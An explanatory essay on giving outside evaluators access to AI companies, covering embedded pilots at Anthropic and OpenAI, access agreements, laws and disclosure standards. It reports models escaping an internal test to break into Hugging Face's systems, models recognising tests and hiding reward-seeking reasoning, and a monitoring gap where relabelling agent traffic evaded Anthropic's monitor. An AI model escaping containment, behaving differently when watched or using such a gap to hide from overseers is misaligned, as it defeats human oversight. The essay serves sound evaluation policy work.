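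METR's October review is more credible than most because it criticised the company that had supplied the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, although METR made small wording changes and clarifications after hearing from the company. METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but could publish less of what it learned, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

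Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in more than one way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

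Red-teamers have another reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. But they could describe the role access played without publishing the attack. For each flaw, a tester could record whether the search used the policy text, the monitor's reasoning or the classifier scores, how many hours it took, and whether the attack still worked from an ordinary account. Readers would learn more about the value of inside information from a dozen such entries by AISI than from either company's account.

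## Access policies for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly tested nearly finished models through a remote interface, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent exceptions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

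One of the flaws at Anthropic is an example of what only an insider could find. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic hid that traffic. METR called this "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider could not have found the flaw by sending messages to the model, because it was in the monitoring.

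### The September 2026 pledges

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact commercially or legally sensitive material from their reports, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

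Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for this kind of work, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant commercial ties to the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
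- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, which can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company gets only a time-limited chance to redact sensitive information.
- Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees".

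The last condition includes the systems, data and physical spaces that senior risk assessors use, as well as private conversations with staff. Some signatories work for organisations, such as METR and Transluce, that hope to be embedded, so they have an interest in generous access. But the first condition restricts how those organisations can earn money.

OpenAI soon published its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

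### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects most of the terms, and Transluce describes its own in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
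| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |
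| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models, their reasoning traces, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |

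Within its one training run, METR can choose what to look for. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

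Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information from the rest of the report. A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

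The rule about conversations probably limits Apollo's reports more than its ability to find problems. If an employee mentions that nobody checks a particular log, Apollo can check it. Similarly, a politician's name was not proof of anything, but it helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors decide what to ask.

### Whether the agreements meet the pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's four outside assessors don't have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Apollo can freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's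 team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from raising concerns that management would rather not hear.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

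The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and the title of Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), suggests something similar. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may have met a weaker commitment it made at the White House later in September, but not Altman's. He still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, so the first phase may be a poor guide to the eventual policy.

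How much the shortfall in access matters depends on what the assessors want to know. METR can search training records for misbehaviour without access to Slack, but assessors who want to know what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm at night probably need it.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when a company's documents aren't enough to establish it, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention weights or gradients,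 although "further appropriate technical means" could include them. It gives no rights to evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance, covers more routine testing. Signatories agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". After releasing a model, they should also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Exceptions include models about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

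American state laws mostly require companies to describe what they do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But the law gives outside evaluators no right of access, and a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

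In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the act takes effect in January 2027 but that the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size.

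A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its commitments, which doesn't require red-teaming. If a company's framework promises to test whether each model will help with biological weapons, an auditor could confirm from documents and interviews that the tests took place, without trying any jailbreaks. Such an audit would miss any failure that the company's own tests had missed.

The newest federal measure is a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. But President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner,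 Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments specifies what they can see. A company could meet the commitment to hire an auditor while giving it very little access.

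### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses too much. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. The danger can depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A model that recognises tests may behave well during them. Testing the final model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

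Apollo also wants outsiders to study training itself, because a bad tendency can become harder to see as training continues. Suppose a model starts writing about how to please its graders at the expense of its users, then learns to do so without writing about it. An evaluator with checkpoints from the middle of training could read the evidence, which would be missing from the final model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report a large change during one phase of training OpenAI's o3, when the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. In another case, Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

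Apollo hopes to carry out these training-run assessments itself, so it has a stake in the argument. But its reasoning is consistent with the audits of planted flaws, in which a sample of the training data revealed problems that no black-box method found without a hint.

Charnock and colleagues argue more broadly for working inside the company. Developers could in theory build a copy of their internal systems for remote evaluators, but outsiders would struggle to verify its accuracy, and it would soon be out of date. Evaluators on site can also follow up when something looks odd. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research noticed limitations in the transcripts they had received and asked for a more complete set. This required extra visits, so an investigation planned for two days lasted six.

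### Why access is not enough

The main reservation about giving outside evaluators more access is that it may not produce useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that it does. The audits of planted flaws give good reason for this concern, since auditors often did no better with white-box tools than with chat alone.

Evaluators can also receive more material than they can use. The Hugging Face incident involved so many records that METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators also couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. A smaller set of records and permission to rerun the model might have been more useful, though nobody has tested this.

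Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of 179 findings of significant risk. They probably respond more often than this suggests, because the study counts only fixes that they announced and attributed to the finding. A company might patch a jailbreak quietly, and outsiders couldn't tell. An evaluator who still had access could repeat the test and find out, which is a good argument for continuous access rather than a single visit.

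### What developers risk

Theft of the weights would be the most serious loss. Remote evaluators need credentials, and someone who stole them could try to copy the model, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. The risk is greater when the interface exposes activations or permits fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can reduce this risk, because the evaluator works in the company's building on its machines and no credentials need to cross the internet.

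Letting evaluators work on site increases the risk to trade secrets. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how engineers solved a problem that a competitor could not. Redaction cannot undo what an evaluator has learned this way, but companies can require a cooling-off period before the evaluator joins a competitor. American law similarly makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators could be less of a risk than ordinary employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

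A third worry is that the attacks will leak. Attackers, and possibly future models, can learn where a monitor is weak by reading a report on it. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to want the flaw fixed before publication, but an open-ended delay would let them suppress the finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's time limit on redactions is a sensible compromise if the company can fix the flaw in that time.

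Some of the risk is legal, because courts can demand documents that an evaluator has written. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that a voluntary system therefore exposes companies that cooperate to more legal risk than those that don't. Giving every company the same legal duties would remove this disadvantage, but neither the state laws nor the White House accord specifies access in enough detail to do so.

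Evaluators need vetting, equipment, supervision and a lot of help from engineers. Attacking live monitors can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Long placements also pose a risk to the public, because evaluators who work with the same people every day may become reluctant to embarrass them. Colleagues who aren't embedded could review their findings, and evaluators could rotate, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

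### Partial remedies

Other industries let outsiders study confidential material without removing it. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank and get read-only access to its systems. In American patent disputes, experts may inspect a competitor's source code on a secured computer, but they may not copy it, and every visit is logged. An AI company could do much the same with training data. It could also let evaluators take a random sample of training environments, since these are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk.

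Through a secure interface, a company can give evaluators the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, which lets them run tests that use a model's weights without handing the weights over. The company has to build and defend the interface, and an evaluator could still extract some information through many queries.

Under a third option, the developer keeps the model, runs tests that evaluators send, and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as a first step for assessing checkpoints. The tests can run alongside training, so they needn't delay it.

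When the developer runs an evaluator's code, it sees the tests and could train future models to pass them, deliberately or not. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer ran the right code on the right model, though someone on site could watch it run. If results take days to arrive, the evaluator loses most of the benefit of learning from one attempt before making the next. That benefit was large for the attackers that Wallace and colleagues tested. This arrangement therefore suits a fixed measurement, such as how often each checkpoint mentions being tested, much better than a search for a new jailbreak.

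### Matching access to the question

No single level of access suits every evaluation. The table gives the least demanding access that the evidence supports for each of four questions.

| Question | Cheapest adequate access | Main cost | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders misuse the product? | An account exempt from bans, the policy text and a strong attacker; filter scores or monitor reasoning if the search stalls | Expert time, from minutes to many hours per jailbreak | A jailbreak leaks before the company fixes it |
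| How bad could the model's behaviour be in the worst case? | Fine-tuning and changes to activations through a secure interface, plus a version without refusals | Computing and a well-defended interface | Theft of a version without safeguards, or a bound that is far too pessimistic |
| Does the model have hidden objectives? | Control over the reply's opening words, samples of training data, some checkpoints and fine-tuning; activations if the model often recognises tests | Weeks of expert work | Exposure of training methods, or a false accusation |
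| Does the company follow its own safety practices? | Logs, incident records, staff interviews and live tests of monitoring, on site | Vetting, supervision and engineers' time | Exposure of trade secrets, or of documents that a court could demand |

For misuse, a better attacker helped more than extra information in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, so a company with a small budget should pay for skilled testers first. Access to filter scores and monitor reasoning should come second, because no controlled experiment has measured how much they help testers attack a deployed product. Testers should also repeat any successful attack from a normal account with bans switched on.

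There is better evidence for the worst-case row. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiment, fine-tuning almost always matched or beat the best prompt attack, though their jailbreak results were much less clear.

The third row includes activations only conditionally because they added little in most audits of planted flaws. The main exception is using them to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. The evidence for checkpoints is thinner, consisting mainly of cases where a tendency changed during training rather than audits that succeeded only with checkpoints.

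Model weights are nearly irrelevant to evaluating company practice. METR needed to know how Anthropic's monitoring sorted traffic, which a complete copy of Claude wouldn't have revealed. This row is based on only a few pilots, but the mechanism is clear enough that more experiments are unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

A developer that fears theft could give outsiders access to its logs and monitoring before it exposes anything close to the weights. But a company shouldn't present one kind of access as a substitute for another, because evaluators with unlimited queries to a helpful-only model still can't tell from those queries whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

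### What "nothing found" should come with

Suppose an evaluator reads a random sample of *n* transcripts and finds no misbehaviour. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the rate, but only for transcripts that could have been in the sample, and only if the evaluator would recognise every case. If the sample came from a share *s* of all activity, and the evaluator recognises a share *d* of real cases, the limit on the overall rate becomes roughly

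$$s\cdot\frac{3}{nd}+(1-s).$$

The second term covers the worst case, in which all the unseen activity is bad. With 1,000 transcripts drawn from 95% of the activity, and an evaluator who recognises half of the real cases, the limit is about 5.6%. Reading ten times as many transcripts lowers it only to about 5.1%, while access to the missing 5% of activity lowers it to 0.6% with no extra reading. The worst case is extreme but not absurd for AI agents, because an agent could have used the setting that METR found at Anthropic to avoid the monitor, and its misbehaviour would then have been concentrated in the traffic that nobody saw.

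Readers therefore need both *s* and *d*. The company has to supply *s* by disclosing how much activity the sample left out. The evaluator can estimate *d* by having someone hide known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

Jailbreak searches need somewhat different details, because testers don't choose their attacks at random. A report that found nothing should include:

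- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on
- what access the evaluators requested, received and didn't receive
- the hours, queries and computing they used, and which kinds of attack they tried
- whether the same methods succeeded on an easier system or on a planted flaw
- how often the model seemed to recognise the test
- what the company could remove from the report, and whether it did

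The fourth item, the team's record of breaking similar systems, matters most, and evaluators probably omit it most often. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours but broke a similar system in five, the result is informative about the new safeguards. If the team has never broken any system, the result may only reflect its lack of skill.

Some evaluators have already promised parts of this. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the agreement. These promises are still unusual, so they are worth negotiating for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), notes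 that disclosure norms vary because evaluators have different positions and interests, and proposes general principles to make results easier to compare.

A report may not mention a problem because the evaluator found none or because it couldn't publish what it found. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so readers shouldn't conclude that such a model has no problems because Transluce's report mentions none. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which included findings from the Anthropic pilot, omitted some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell where to be cautious.

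Exit clauses, which let a company block publication, can distort the public record of reviews. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and find serious problems in five, and companies block four of those five. The public sees six reports, only one of which describes serious problems, and might conclude that about 17% of reviews find them when the true figure is 50%. Charnock and colleagues suggest that even where such a clause exists, the public should learn the purpose and dates of every review. Readers could then see that four reports were missing.
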